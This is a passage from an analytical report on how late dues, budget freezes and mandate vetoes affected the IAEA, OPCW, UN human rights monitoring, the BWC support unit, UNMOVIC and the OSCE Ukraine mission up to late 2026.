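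A few governments that want an agreement can fund its monitoring quickly through voluntary contributions, without waiting for some 180 members to approve a larger budget. But they can change their minds while the inspections still have years to run, as the United States did when it left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Voluntary contributions also do little for staffing if the agency keeps to its policy on salaries. Without a larger regular budget, the agency has to take experienced inspectors from inspections in other countries, which reduces coverage there even if donors pay for everything else.

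More recently, war and Iran's refusal of access have been the obstacles to inspection. The IAEA stopped all inspections in Iran in February 2026 because of the fighting. It resumed some work in early June with a visit to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, according to Director General Rafael Grossi's statement to the board (IAEA, 2026). Inspectors had not returned to the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and the agency had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium since then. It should normally check such material every month, and by November 2026 it had missed about 17 checks.

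A stoppage of this kind saves little money. In November 2026 the IAEA said it was "fully prepared" to return to Iran at short notice. To stay ready, it has to maintain its equipment and keep paying inspectors who cannot do their main job. If Iran reopens its sites, the agency will have to search for material it has lost track of. That will probably be a much larger task than the missed monthly checks would have been, and a frozen budget leaves little room for it.

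### The 2026 cash crisis

The IAEA had already come close to running out of cash in September 2023. Grossi told the board that he didn't know whether he could pay salaries in a month's time, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*. Members then paid, and the agency had enough cash throughout 2024.

By November 2025 the IAEA again had a serious liquidity shortage, which Grossi attributed to late payments, according to the European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025). All the EU's member states had paid their dues in full. In June 2026 Grossi told the board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, about when the United Nations also expected to run out of money. More than half of the IAEA's members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid that year, according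 to the European Union's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026).

Carlson and Tilemann write that the United States and China together account for 45 per cent of the annual budget, or roughly $250 million, and that both have increasingly paid late. The $250 million is the amount due from them each year, so their actual debt could be smaller or larger.

Late payment by these two members is enough to cause a crisis at the IAEA in the summer, even if every other member pays in January. Suppose the others do, and the agency spends evenly through the year and has no reserve. The other members' 55 per cent would then last until about 20 July. If only the United States failed to pay, and its share were still a quarter, the money would last until about the end of September. Grossi's warning of mid-August falls between these dates. The real position was more complicated, because many smaller members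 were also late and the agency had some money in hand.

The IAEA had already made savings, including on staff benefits, to cope with the frozen budget, but savings on this scale could not make up for missing dues. The €4.4 million in efficiencies for 2026 and 2027 equals less than four days of regular budget spending, and the agency planned to reinvest it in other work.

A larger working capital fund would help more. In the same simplified example, the agency would need a reserve of about €88 million to keep operating if the United States and China both paid on 1 October, and about €199 million if they paid only at the end of December. Grossi had promised members a proposal on the fund, which they were to discuss with the 2027 budget update. The fund would need to be large because the two biggest payers can be late together, and much of its money would probably have to come from them too.

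The IAEA kept working past mid-August. Its inspectors visited Bushehr again from 12 to 15 September, and in November the agency was still reporting to its members on Iran. It is less clear how the agency covered the shortfall, or how much the United States and China had paid by then. The visits to Bushehr are a poor test of whether inspections elsewhere suffered, because an agency short of money would probably protect its work in Iran and postpone a routine visit to a country that nobody was worried about.

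On 9 September, Carlson and Tilemann were still describing an "ongoing financial crisis". They point out that uncertainty over money disrupts an organisation's work even when the organisation survives, because managers have to reschedule activities and sometimes cancel them. On 20 October, Andrea Stricker of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, wrote in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (2026) that the United States was reportedly restricting money for two leading nonproliferation agencies, even though the State Department had said they directly advanced American security.

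### The argument over restraint

Large contributors have a reasonable case for limiting budgets. At the General Conference, countries that pay very little could easily outvote the few that pay most of the bill and raise the budget at almost no cost to themselves. A fixed ceiling gives the main payers some protection and forces managers to decide which work matters most. A government that thinks the ceiling is too low for a particular programme can still fund it voluntarily.

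Grossi has expressed some sympathy for the large payers. In August 2026 he said that the United Nations needed to restore trust with the United States and the rest of the Geneva Group, which he called the top ten contributors. He thought many of them privately agreed with American criticism, and noted that none had offered to pay the American share. TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors* reports that he did not find it "illogical" for a government that pays 22 to 25 per cent to withhold money from an institution whose direction it dislikes, though he insisted that dues are an obligation. Grossi was talking about the United Nations rather than his own agency, and as a candidate for UN secretary-general he had good reason not to offend Washington.

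Carlson and Tilemann object to applying the same limit to every organisation. They call zero-growth policies "blunt instruments" and want members to judge each agency's needs separately. Their criticism is strong in the case of safeguards because the IAEA has to verify nuclear material wherever the treaty requires it, whereas an organisation that runs conferences can hold fewer of them. If the IAEA's budget stays fixed while countries build more facilities, it has to either do fewer checks at each site or depend more on donors.

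Their proposal would still need some limit on growth, since almost any organisation can argue that its needs are exceptional. The budget could grow with the number of facilities and the amount of material under safeguards, which are fairly objective measures. Large payers might accept this more readily than a general promise to consider the agency's needs.

The case for restraint also does little to justify late payment. Members agreed to freeze the budget for 2026 and 2027, which gave the large payers the ceiling they wanted. A government that then pays late leaves the agency with less to spend than the budget that government helped to set. Carlson and Tilemann call the delays "bullying behaviour" and think they could influence the agency's priorities. They also complain that the two largest payers exploit the good conduct of Japan, South Korea and Australia, which pay in full and on time.

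### Two years without paying

Carlson and Tilemann believe that the IAEA's only penalty for unpaid dues, the loss of a member's vote after two years, has so far been enough to prevent long defaults. They may be right, but governments could have other reasons to pay, such as wanting the inspections to continue. The United States seemed to care little about losing its vote at the test-ban organisation in 2007. It probably has more to lose at the IAEA, where the board passes resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme.

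The rule gives almost no protection against late payment. A government can pay each year's dues on the last day of that year and keep its vote, because it is never a full year behind, while the IAEA manages without the money for twelve months. The United States and China could each withhold two full years of dues before crossing the limit. Their combined arrears would leave the agency short of about €398 million at current budgets, or 90 per cent of a year's regular budget, and it would run out of cash long before either country lost its vote.

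When the IAEA warned of cash shortages in 2023, 2025 and 2026, its largest payers were still far from losing their votes. A shorter deadline would put pressure on them sooner, but it might also take votes away from poor countries whose late payments do the agency little harm. Even a government that fears losing its vote can wait until just before the deadline, and its influence over the agency grows as the agency gets closer to missing its payroll.

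## Late dues and refund rules at the chemical weapons body and the United Nations

The IAEA had expected to run out of cash in August 2026 but was still sending out inspectors after that. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), however, told its divisions in November 2026 to pause operational work from 1 December, because about a quarter of its budget for the year had not arrived. The United Nations (UN) had a similar shortfall in 2025, and its refund rule threatened to worsen its finances in the following years.

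### How the OPCW ran out of cash

The OPCW, based in The Hague, checks whether states comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. It has 193 member states and had about 500 staff in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (2021). Its inspectors verify the destruction of weapons and visit commercial chemical plants that could be misused to make them.

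OPCW members approved spending of €82.9 million for 2026, with €80.0 million to come from assessed contributions. The OPCW (2025) budget decision urges every state to pay in full within 30 days of receiving its bill. At the time, 32 states were in arrears.

The United States is the largest payer, with a share of 22 per cent in 2021. The Congressional Research Service notes that it has sometimes paid late because its financial year begins in October and the OPCW's begins in January. Such a delay is predictable, and a large enough reserve can cover it.

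After earlier cash problems, the OPCW prepared for late payment by rebuilding its working capital fund and managing its budget more tightly between 2016 and 2024, according to its *Financial Statements of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025). It also keeps a contingency margin in its budget and reports to members every month on who still owes money. Even so, the accounts list unpaid dues as a significant risk. In the November 2025 budget decision, members noted that the OPCW relied on the fund to cover cash shortfalls. They set the fund a target of €8 million to €9 million for the next two years, or between five and six weeks of spending.

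By 23 November 2026 the €8 million reserve was gone. Sabrina Dallafior, who had become director-general in July, told members that the organisation was in a "precarious situation" (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* reports a shortfall of about €20 million, which is two and a half times the size of the reserve.

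If the OPCW had spent €80 million evenly through the year, the roughly €60 million that arrived would have lasted until the end of September, and the reserve would have covered only about five more weeks, until about 6 November. The reserve actually lasted slightly longer, perhaps because of the contingency margin or because managers had already slowed spending.

The United States probably owed most of the missing money. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* reports that the weapons expert Gregory Koblentz told Reuters the country had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million for 2026 by October. If it paid nothing more before Dallafior spoke, it owed €13.6 million, or about two-thirds of the missing money. Other members would then have owed about €6 million, which the reserve alone could have covered. A State Department spokesperson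 declined to discuss specific payments but said the United States valued both the OPCW's mission and efficient use of its budget, according to HeadTopics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因*.

Dallafior told staff that the December pause would also apply to training and deployments to Syria, both partly funded by voluntary contributions. A donor's money for a trip is of limited use if the regular budget cannot cover the rest.

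Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000 in November 2026, according to *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* on the Egyptian news site elbalad.news. Both gifts went to trust funds for specific purposes. Even without that restriction, they would have covered less than a tenth of the gap. The site also reports that Dallafior warned the OPCW might suspend its activities from 1 January 2027. Whether it does would depend largely on how quickly members pay the new bills that fall due around then.

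### The dispute over 210 or 241 inspections

Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 inspections a year at chemical plants. Members endorsed that number again in 2023, but the revised draft budget for 2026 provided for only 210. In *Administrative and Financial Matters*, a statement to the OPCW's executive council, India argued that 241 inspections were possible even with zero nominal growth in the budget, and that returning to the earlier level should not count as an increase.

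India wanted 241 inspections in each year, but members adopted 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) welcomed the budget and urged the secretariat to make sure that the 241 inspections took place. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* also welcomed the return to 241.

The reduction appears to have saved little money. The verification budget rises from €33.2 million in 2026 to €34.2 million in 2027, an increase of about €963,000. If all of that paid for the 31 extra inspections, each would cost about €31,000. This estimate is rough because the same budget covers other work and pay may rise. On these figures, cutting 13 per cent of its industry inspections saved the OPCW little more than 1 per cent of its budget. Inspectors are paid whether or not they travel, so cancelling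 a trip saves only the travel costs.

With the same number of plants, cutting inspections from 241 to 210 makes the average wait between visits about 15 per cent longer. The approved budget included this cut, so it would have happened even if every member had paid on 1 January. Late dues caused a separate loss, the pause in December. If the 210 inspections were spread evenly over the year, 17 or 18 would fall in December, and losing them would bring the total to about 192, a fifth below 241. The inspectors may have finished most of the year's visits before December, in which case the loss would be smaller.

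The convention is meant to protect another part of the OPCW's work from this problem by requiring states that have chemical weapons or former weapons factories to reimburse the full cost of inspecting them. The United States paid €3.5 million under this rule in its 2018 financial year. For 2026, the OPCW expected only about €248,000 from all states together, because most of the declared weapons are gone. Some states have not paid these bills either. Industry inspections have no such income and depend on the common budget.

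### Money for Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013, and by 2014 the OPCW had verified the destruction of the stockpile Syria had declared. But President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons, as Koblentz (2026) recounts in *Chemical Security Is National Security*. Since Assad's fall in December 2024, inspectors and the new Syrian authorities have found large quantities of weapons that his government never declared. They destroyed 42 munitions in August 2026, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

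The OPCW therefore ran short of money just as it gained the access in Syria it had lacked for years. The IAEA has the opposite problem in Iran, where it says it is ready to inspect but the government keeps it out. The OPCW's access depends on a transitional government and a fragile security situation, so it may not last through a long pause.

In its accounts for 2024, the OPCW warned that it would need "substantially more resources" for its work in Syria, at least temporarily, and that the extent of the country's old weapons programme was still unknown. Donors had paid for most of this work. In November 2025, members put a special fund for Syria into the budget for the first time.

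The special fund received €438,498 for 2026, about half of one per cent of the budget, from an old surplus rather than new dues. By comparison, Britain alone has given £3.5 million to the separate trust fund for Syria since Assad fell. Members said that donors should remain the main source of money for as long as that was sustainable, that each new payment into the special fund would need another decision, and that the special fund set no precedent.

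The fund's exemption from the usual refund rules may be the more useful part of the decision. Money left at the end of a year stays in the fund, and members get it back only if they close the fund and do not agree on another use. This suits work in Syria, because the OPCW cannot know in advance when it will find weapons or when it will be safe to destroy them.

Koblentz wrote in October 2026 that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. In its 2019 financial year, the United States gave the OPCW $10.3 million through a voluntary programme that generally supported the work in Syria. That is about twenty times what members put into the new fund. The regular budget now includes the Syria mission, but replacing a donor of that size would take far more than this.

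### Late dues that turn into a surplus

Most of the cash surplus at the OPCW has historically been dues that arrived too late to use in the year they were meant for, rather than money the organisation didn't need. The budget decision avoids the term "cash surplus" because it can mislead, and instead uses "LMR", which stands for late payments, miscellaneous income and released commitments (money set aside for bills that turned out to be smaller or never came).

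Suppose a state pays its 2023 dues to the OPCW in full, but not until 2024. By then managers have cancelled the work that the money would have paid for, including inspections that will never take place. The 2023 budget has closed and the 2024 budget has its own dues, so the late payment becomes a surplus. Under the normal rules, the surplus goes back to the members, including those that paid late, unless the members agree to use it for something else.

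The OPCW had a surplus of €3.4 million for 2023. It could report the final figure only after closing its 2024 accounts, and its members decided in November 2025 what to do with the money.

| Use of the 2023 surplus | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, business continuity and building security | €1.75 million |
| General budget, 2026 | €0.40 million |
| General budget, 2027 | €0.84 million |
| Syria mission | €0.44 million |

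About 64 per cent of the surplus went into the two special funds. The other 36 per cent went into the general budget, where it covered spending that members' dues would otherwise have paid for. This was close to a refund, although no member received any money.

The largest share went to security at the OPCW's headquarters, which demonstrators had violently entered in December 2021. The remaining work on the perimeter, including a new fence, gates and guardhouse, would cost an estimated €6 million. A surplus is a reasonable way to pay for one-time expenses like these, and the test-ban treaty organisation similarly used part of its surplus to replace equipment. Neither body can safely use a surplus to hire an inspector, since there may be none the following year to pay the salary.

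Members' dues were set to rise by 1.1 per cent in 2027, to €80.9 million, but members expected the next surplus, from 2024, to cancel the increase. India had proposed using that surplus for inspections if money was short. Under its proposal, late dues would have funded the kind of work they were originally meant for, three years later than planned.

If the United States pays the rest of its 2026 dues in 2027, the money will arrive too late to send out the inspectors who stayed at home in December 2026. The OPCW can first use it to refill its reserve. If the timetable matches that of the 2023 surplus, members would decide in late 2028 what to do with anything left over.

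### A refund of money that never came

The OPCW's surplus consists largely of money it has received. At the UN, by contrast, members could receive a refund of money that nobody had paid, because the UN had to credit them with the unspent part of the approved budget even when it had held back spending only because it had no cash.

If an organisation has a budget of 100 and a member whose share is 23 pays nothing, the organisation collects 77 and spends all of it. Its account is empty, but it has spent 23 less than the approved budget. Under the old rule it must credit that 23 to its members, which reduces their next bill from 100 to 77.

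The members that pay owe 77 per cent of this smaller bill, so they pay about 59. If the organisation spends the 59, its budget again looks underspent, this time by 41, and the next bill falls to 59. The table continues the example, assuming that the budget stays at 100, that the same member never pays, and that each credit appears in the next year's bill. With cash-backed refunds, the organisation returns only money it has received and not spent.

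| Year | Bill under the old rule | Cash received | Bill with cash-backed refunds | Cash received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 77 | 100 | 77 |
| 2 | 77 | 59 | 100 | 77 |
| 3 | 59 | 46 | 100 | 77 |

The old rule reduces the organisation's cash by 40 per cent in two years, even though the members that pay do so in full. The member that pays nothing benefits, because its share of each credit lowers its bill. After three years it owes 54 under the old rule and 69 under the new one.

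The rule does much less harm if the missing money arrives a year late. The organisation then collects 77 from the second year's reduced bill and 23 in old debt, for a total of the 100 it needs. Such a rule may have lasted so long because it works tolerably well when members pay late, although it works very badly when a large member stops paying.

Governments also have a good reason to want a refund rule, because returning real savings stops an organisation from asking for more than it needs and building up a reserve that nobody approved. In the example, however, there are no savings, and the members that paid have already received 77 worth of work for their 77.

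The UN's figures for 2025 are very close to the example. It collected 76.7 per cent of the year's assessed contributions to the regular budget and ended the year with $1.57 billion outstanding. If the 2025 bill was about the same size as the $3.3 billion for 2026, the unpaid 23.3 per cent came to about $770 million, and roughly half of the outstanding debt was from earlier years. If the UN cut its spending by the whole shortfall, the old rule would have required it to credit members with that amount, even though it had never received the money.

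In June 2026 the General Assembly agreed to a four-year trial of cash-backed refunds, the reform Human Rights Watch called a key step towards easing the crisis. The trial should stop unpaid dues from shrinking later bills. It does not make members pay their dues, and in the example the organisation still has only 77 to spend on a programme that costs 100. The old rule could return after four years if members do not extend the trial.

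Late payments can still cause trouble under the new rule. When the United States paid $725 million towards the regular budget in September 2026, the UN had little more than three months left to spend it. Managers need time to hire investigators and send them abroad, and some of the work they cancelled in spring can no longer be done in autumn. Money still in the account in December is a real surplus, even under a cash-backed rule. The OPCW's experience suggests that the UN would also need permission to keep some of it.

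### Half as many human rights missions

The UN's human rights office sends staff to interview victims and witnesses, visit prisons and investigate reported abuses. It carried out about 11,000 monitoring missions in 2024 and about 5,000 in 2025, a fall of 55 per cent.

That is more than twice the 23 per cent shortfall in dues, probably partly because travel is easier to cut than staff. An office that spends 75 per cent of its money on staff and loses 14 per cent of its income would have to cut travel and other costs by more than half to keep all its staff.

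The human rights office also gets much of its money from voluntary contributions, and several large donors were cutting aid in 2025. The fall in missions reflects both unpaid dues and donor cuts, and nobody can work out the effect of the unpaid dues from the total alone. The number of missions is also an imperfect measure of monitoring, since a day trip to a nearby prison may count the same as two weeks in a conflict zone. The office lost less than 55 per cent of what it would have learned if managers cancelled the least important missions first, but it may have lost more if they cancelled the most expensive ones, because those are often to remote places that nobody else is monitoring.

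The inquiry into abuses in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo is a clearer case. The UN Human Rights Council ordered it in February 2025, after the M23 rebel group captured the city of Goma, but its start was delayed because the UN lacked the cash to staff it.

New inquiries are especially vulnerable to a shortage of cash because they have to recruit investigators when the organisation is trying not to hire anyone. Existing teams already have people under contract, whom managers will try to keep. While a new inquiry waits to start, witnesses flee or forget details, people lose phones with videos on them, and those responsible have more time to hide evidence. Even if the inquiry later receives all the money it was promised, its report can be weaker than if it had started on time.

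### Arrears and deliberate budget cuts

Some governments want the UN to do less human rights monitoring, and they can try to cut its budget directly. Human rights groups have accused China and Russia in particular of using negotiations in the General Assembly's budget committee to reduce money and posts for investigations. Budget cuts and arrears can both prevent investigators from travelling, but they work differently and need different remedies.

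A government can withhold its dues without other members' support, but doing so breaks its legal obligation. The shortage affects everything funded from the regular budget, including work the government supports, although managers decide which activities to protect. A government can instead seek cuts in the committee, which the rules allow. It can target a particular inquiry this way, but it has to persuade or outlast other members because the committee usually decides by consensus. That practice gives a determined minority considerable bargaining power.

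The committee's cut and the missing dues add up. Suppose an investigation needs 10, the committee approves 8, and the UN has cash for only 77 per cent of what was approved. The investigation receives about 6.2. Of the 3.8 it lacks, the committee's cut accounts for 2 and the missing dues for 1.8. If every member then paid its arrears, the investigation would get back the 1.8, but its supporters would have to win the next budget negotiation to recover the other 2.

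For the same reason, the reform of the refund rule protects human rights monitoring from only one of these threats. The reform may keep cash in the organisation, but the committee can still approve less money for investigators or abolish their posts.

Arrears can also make deliberate budget cuts easier to win. An inquiry that could not hire anyone will have spent little that year, so its opponents can argue that it did not need so large a budget. A general cash crisis also helps them because every delegation is already looking for savings. China has been involved in both the deliberate cuts and the cash crisis, which Human Rights Watch says it helped cause, along with the United States. A proposal to remove an investigator's post leaves little doubt that a government intends to weaken monitoring, but it is hard to infer that intent from late payment.

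### A small reserve for the biological weapons unit

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Member states submit yearly declarations about their laboratories and other relevant activities, and a small Implementation Support Unit in Geneva collects these and organises meetings. The unit had only three staff when members created it in 2006. The unit cannot check whether a declaration is true, so it is at most the beginning of a monitoring body.

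The unit is part of the UN's disarmament office, but members of the convention pay for it separately. In 2017 and 2018, so many members were behind on their payments that the unit ran short of money, which put its staff's jobs and the convention's meetings in doubt. The sums were tiny by UN standards, but the unit had no reserve, and UN rules barred it from committing money it had not yet received.

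At the end of 2018, members agreed to create a working capital fund. It works like the OPCW's fund, except that the initial money came from voluntary contributions rather than from all members.

The arrangement worked well enough to keep the unit running, and in 2022 members extended its mandate to 2027 and added a fourth post. It is hard to say how much the reserve helped, because members also began watching payments more closely after the shortage.

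A body this small can build a reserve more easily, because one or two governments can fill it and the reserve only has to cover late dues worth a few salaries and some conference time. The OPCW's reserve of €8 million was much larger, but it was less than half of what the United States owed for 2026. To survive a full year without its largest payer, the OPCW would have needed a reserve of at least €17 million, and it could not have survived another such year until that money was repaid.

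## Inspection bodies that closed when their mandate ended

The United Nations' weapons inspectors for Iraq had enough money for ten years of work, whereas the OPCW's reserve covered about five weeks. In June 2005 the inspectors' account held $121.1 million, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 2 November 2005 from the Secretary-General* (2005), and they were spending about $1 million a month. The Security Council closed the body two years later and gave the remaining money to Iraq. A monitoring mission in Ukraine and a panel of experts on North Korea also closed, although most of the governments responsible for them wanted them to continue.

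### How Iraqi oil paid for inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme, and the Council set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with the rest.

The Council wanted Iraq to pay for the inspections. It offered to let Iraq sell a limited amount of oil under UN control, with the costs taken from the proceeds, but Iraq refused. In 1992 the Council told governments to hand over Iraqi oil money frozen in their banks. This money and voluntary contributions funded UNSCOM for its first five years. Governments also lent it many of its inspectors and kept paying their salaries. That saved the UN money, but when Iraq accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States, the accusation was easier to believe because governments were paying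 many of the inspectors.

UNSCOM's income became steadier at the end of 1996, when Iraq began selling oil under the UN's oil-for-food programme. UNSCOM had little time to benefit, because its inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let them return. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which was funded with oil money from the start.

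Foreign buyers of Iraqi oil paid into a UN escrow account rather than paying Iraq. The UN divided the money by fixed percentages. From December 2000, 25 per cent went to people and companies harmed by Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, according to the UN Compensation Commission's *The Compensation Fund*. UNMOVIC received 0.8 per cent, according to UN News' *At Iraq's request, Security Council transfers funds to nuclear watchdog agency*, and most of the rest paid for food, medicine and other civilian goods for Iraq.

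The inspectors' 0.8 per cent went into a separate account, from which the UN paid for salaries, travel and equipment. The United Nations' *UNMOVIC* notes that the commission's staff were UN employees, unlike UNSCOM's staff, who were paid by their home governments.

For every $100 of oil that Iraq sold, 80 cents went to inspections. At that rate, $1.5 billion of sales would cover the $12 million a year that UNMOVIC was spending in 2005. Iraq sold several times that much in a typical year, so the account built up a large surplus.

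This was an unusually secure way to fund a monitoring body. No legislature had to approve the money each year, and no large member could withhold it. Iraq could cut off the income only by giving up its own legal oil exports. But it depended on sanctions that gave the UN control over Iraq's main source of income, a power few monitoring bodies will ever have over the states they inspect.

### Four years without access

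UNMOVIC spent its first three years outside Iraq because Saddam Hussein's government would not admit it. The oil money let it recruit and train inspectors meanwhile, so it could start quickly once Iraq agreed to inspections in November 2002. The inspectors left in March 2003, just before a US-led coalition invaded, and never returned, as the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Ends UNMOVIC* reports. The coalition used its own search team, the Iraq Survey Group, instead. UNMOVIC spent less than four months of its seven and a half years inspecting inside Iraq.

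After the oil-for-food programme ended in 2003, UNMOVIC ran on money it had saved, which Iraq's new government wanted. In 2005, according to RFE/RL, Iraq's UN ambassador called the inspectors "irrelevant" and asked for about $400 million of oil revenue still in a UN account. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Iraq was also losing patience with UNMOVIC's cost of $1 million a month.

The Security Council redirected some of UNMOVIC's escrow money before it closed the commission. It used about $20 million to pay dues that Iraq owed the UN, and in November 2005 it sent more than $2 million to the IAEA for the same purpose. Together these transfers would have funded UNMOVIC for nearly two years. They show that money in escrow is not secure if whoever set up the account can change its purpose, as the Council could whenever enough members agreed.

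Iraq could fairly complain that it was paying for inspectors who could not inspect, and that nobody had found the weapons they were supposed to look for. There was still some case for keeping a small expert team. Demetrius Perricos, UNMOVIC's acting head, warned in his last briefing to the UN Security Council (2007) that armed groups might try to obtain small amounts of toxic material in Iraq.

On 29 June 2007 the UN Security Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate with immediate effect, by 14 votes to none with Russia abstaining (United Nations, 2007). Under *Resolution 1762 (2007)*, Iraq received the money UNMOVIC had not already committed. According to an American diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*, Russia abstained because the United States and Britain had not given the Council the parts of the Iraq Survey Group's findings that it had asked for.

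UNMOVIC's mandate had no end date, so closing it required at least nine of the Security Council's 15 votes, with none of the five permanent members voting against. Russia could have vetoed the closure but did not. Iraq wanted its oil revenue back, but money played only a small part. UNMOVIC closed mainly because the two governments with the most influence in Iraq considered its job finished and no permanent member objected strongly enough to stop them.

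### The monitoring mission in Ukraine

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 participating states, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States. In March 2014, as Russia was annexing Crimea, the OSCE sent a Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine. The monitors used patrols and drones to report on fighting and living conditions, mostly along the front line in the east.

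The mission was large by OSCE standards. The OSCE's *Special Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2021) records that members approved €91.3 million in assessed contributions for the year from April 2021. That was two-thirds the size of the OSCE's separate ordinary budget. Voluntary contributions covered the rest of the mission's costs, and governments lent it staff. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, the OSCE evacuated almost 500 observers, according to TASS.

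Members approved the mission's mandate and budget together, one year at a time. The OSCE made these decisions by consensus, so any of the 57 states could close the mission by refusing to renew it. In 2021 Armenia withheld its agreement until hours before the deadline. commonspace.eu's *Armenia accused of brinkmanship over extension of OSCE Special Monitoring Mission* describes this as an apparent protest over the OSCE's priorities. Armenia said all conflicts in the region deserved the same urgency and wanted the OSCE to adopt the budgets for its conflict work together.

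Some of the mission's supporters worried about its reliance on donors. Canada wanted to reduce the voluntary share of the budget to zero, and Britain would have preferred larger assessed contributions. These changes would have made the mission's income more predictable, but they would not have removed the yearly vote. Some of Russia's complaints in 2021 were also about money. It argued that the mission had millions of euros left over each year and could spend less on vehicles and staff, but it still agreed to the extension.

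On 31 March 2022 Russia refused to extend the mandate of the OSCE monitoring mission to Ukraine. The journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein reported in *Russia blocks mandate extension of OSCE monitoring mission to Ukraine* (2022) that the mission would go into a limited administrative mode while talks continued. Its managers wanted to keep paying staff, and one senior official pointed to a rule that lets the OSCE keep spending when members have not agreed on a budget.

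In *On the mandate and budget of the OSCE Special Monitoring Mission*, Russia's ambassador Alexander Lukashevich (2022) argued that the rule could not apply to a mission without a mandate. He asked why governments should pay the full price for a mission that was doing nothing, and objected to extending staff contracts until March 2023. He also said that members would have to deal with the closure before working on the whole organisation's 2022 budget.

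His legal argument had some force, because the rule allows spending when a budget is late but does not extend an expired mandate. Salaries alone would not have given the monitors permission to work. The OSCE announced on 28 April that it would close the mission, and said Russia's position had left it no choice (OSCE, 2022). Russia also refused to renew a second OSCE operation, which had been in Ukraine for 23 years. Three members of the monitoring mission were still in detention in Donetsk and Luhansk more than six months later, according to the OSCE (2022).

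War had already forced the monitors out, as it later forced the IAEA's inspectors out of Iran, so renewing the mandate might not have restored much monitoring in 2022. But it would have kept an organisation ready to return after a ceasefire. Any new mission now needs the agreement of all 57 states, including Russia.

Closing the mission was also expensive. The OSCE's assessed income for it fell by €45.7 million between 2022 and 2023, according to its *Financial Report and Financial Statements and the Report of the External Auditor* for 2023. A quarter of the last annual budget, about €23 million, would have covered January to March 2022, and the other €23 million or so probably went towards the closure.

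### Five years on the 2021 budget

The rule that Lukashevich and the mission's managers argued over kept the rest of the OSCE running. Under the OSCE's *Financial Regulations* (1996), as later amended, if members haven't agreed a new budget, the organisation may spend up to a quarter of its previous one by 31 March and then one-twelfth of it each month until they do. The last approved budget was €138.2 million for 2021, so the OSCE could spend €34.6 million in the first three months of a year and €11.5 million in each month after that.

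The rule has no time limit. The OSCE relied on it from the start of 2022 until March 2026 to pay salaries and fund offices and field operations that still had mandates. Without it, a single state could have blocked salary payments.

The OSCE could not easily adapt its spending to new needs, however. Moving money between main programmes or spending more than the monthly limit requires a decision by the Permanent Council, in which all participating states are represented. Members authorised extra spending in September 2023, and in October 2025 officials gave them another forecast of the year's costs, which led to a further OSCE decision (2025). Managers can plan only cautiously, because they don't know whether or when every state will agree.

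Staff pay rose with prices while the budget stayed frozen, so the OSCE set up a voluntary fund for essential non-staff costs. Some governments contributed their shares of an old cash surplus and money returned to them from the closure of the Ukraine mission. This covered part of the shortfall, but left a few willing states paying for basic services that all 57 used.

Unlike the UN in 2026, the OSCE had enough cash to pay its bills but lacked permission to spend more. Its cash and investments rose from €133.3 million at the end of 2021 to €173.9 million at the end of 2023. It couldn't spend all of this freely, because a large part belonged to donors' projects or had to be returned to donors.

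The fallback may also have prolonged the dispute, because governments could veto a budget without having to take responsibility for closing the organisation. According to Stephanie Liechtenstein's *OSCE adopts annual budget for 2026 after five-year gridlock* (2026), Russia blocked budgets mainly because it disliked the work of the OSCE's human rights office, while Armenia and Azerbaijan did so over the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict. A government that wanted the OSCE to spend less got part of what it wanted each year the deadlock continued.

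Reuters' *OSCE nations agree on first budget in five years* (2026) reports that the United States instead said it might leave the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), and demanded a budget cut of more than 10 per cent. On 19 March 2026 members agreed a budget of €123.1 million, 10.9 per cent below the 2021 figure. More than 100 of about 2,000 staff would have to go, according to the OSCE (2026). *OSCE 2026 unified budget approved* (2026), published by Italy's delegation to the OSCE, reports budget cuts of between 8 and 8.9 per cent for the field missions it lists, about the same as for the human rights office and other autonomous institutions.

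After inflation, the cut since 2021 was much deeper. Even with inflation of only 3 per cent a year, the new budget would buy 23 per cent less than the 2021 budget did, and inflation in Europe was well above that in 2022 and 2023. The agreement also reduced the OSCE's fallback funding, because if members fail to agree again, it will have to manage each month on one-twelfth of a smaller budget.

Members did agree on a 2027 budget in late November 2026. It totals €123 million and relies partly on a temporary pay freeze, according to Vindobona's *Agreement Reached Just Before the Summit* (2026). But members do not always pay their dues. Russia owed almost €22 million at the end of 2025, according to Ukraine's mission in Vienna, cited in LB.ua's *В ОБСЄ вперше за пять років погодили річний бюджет* (2026). When a state owes two full years of dues, the Permanent Council must take "concrete measures"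 to make it pay, but the Council normally needs the debtor's agreement to do anything.

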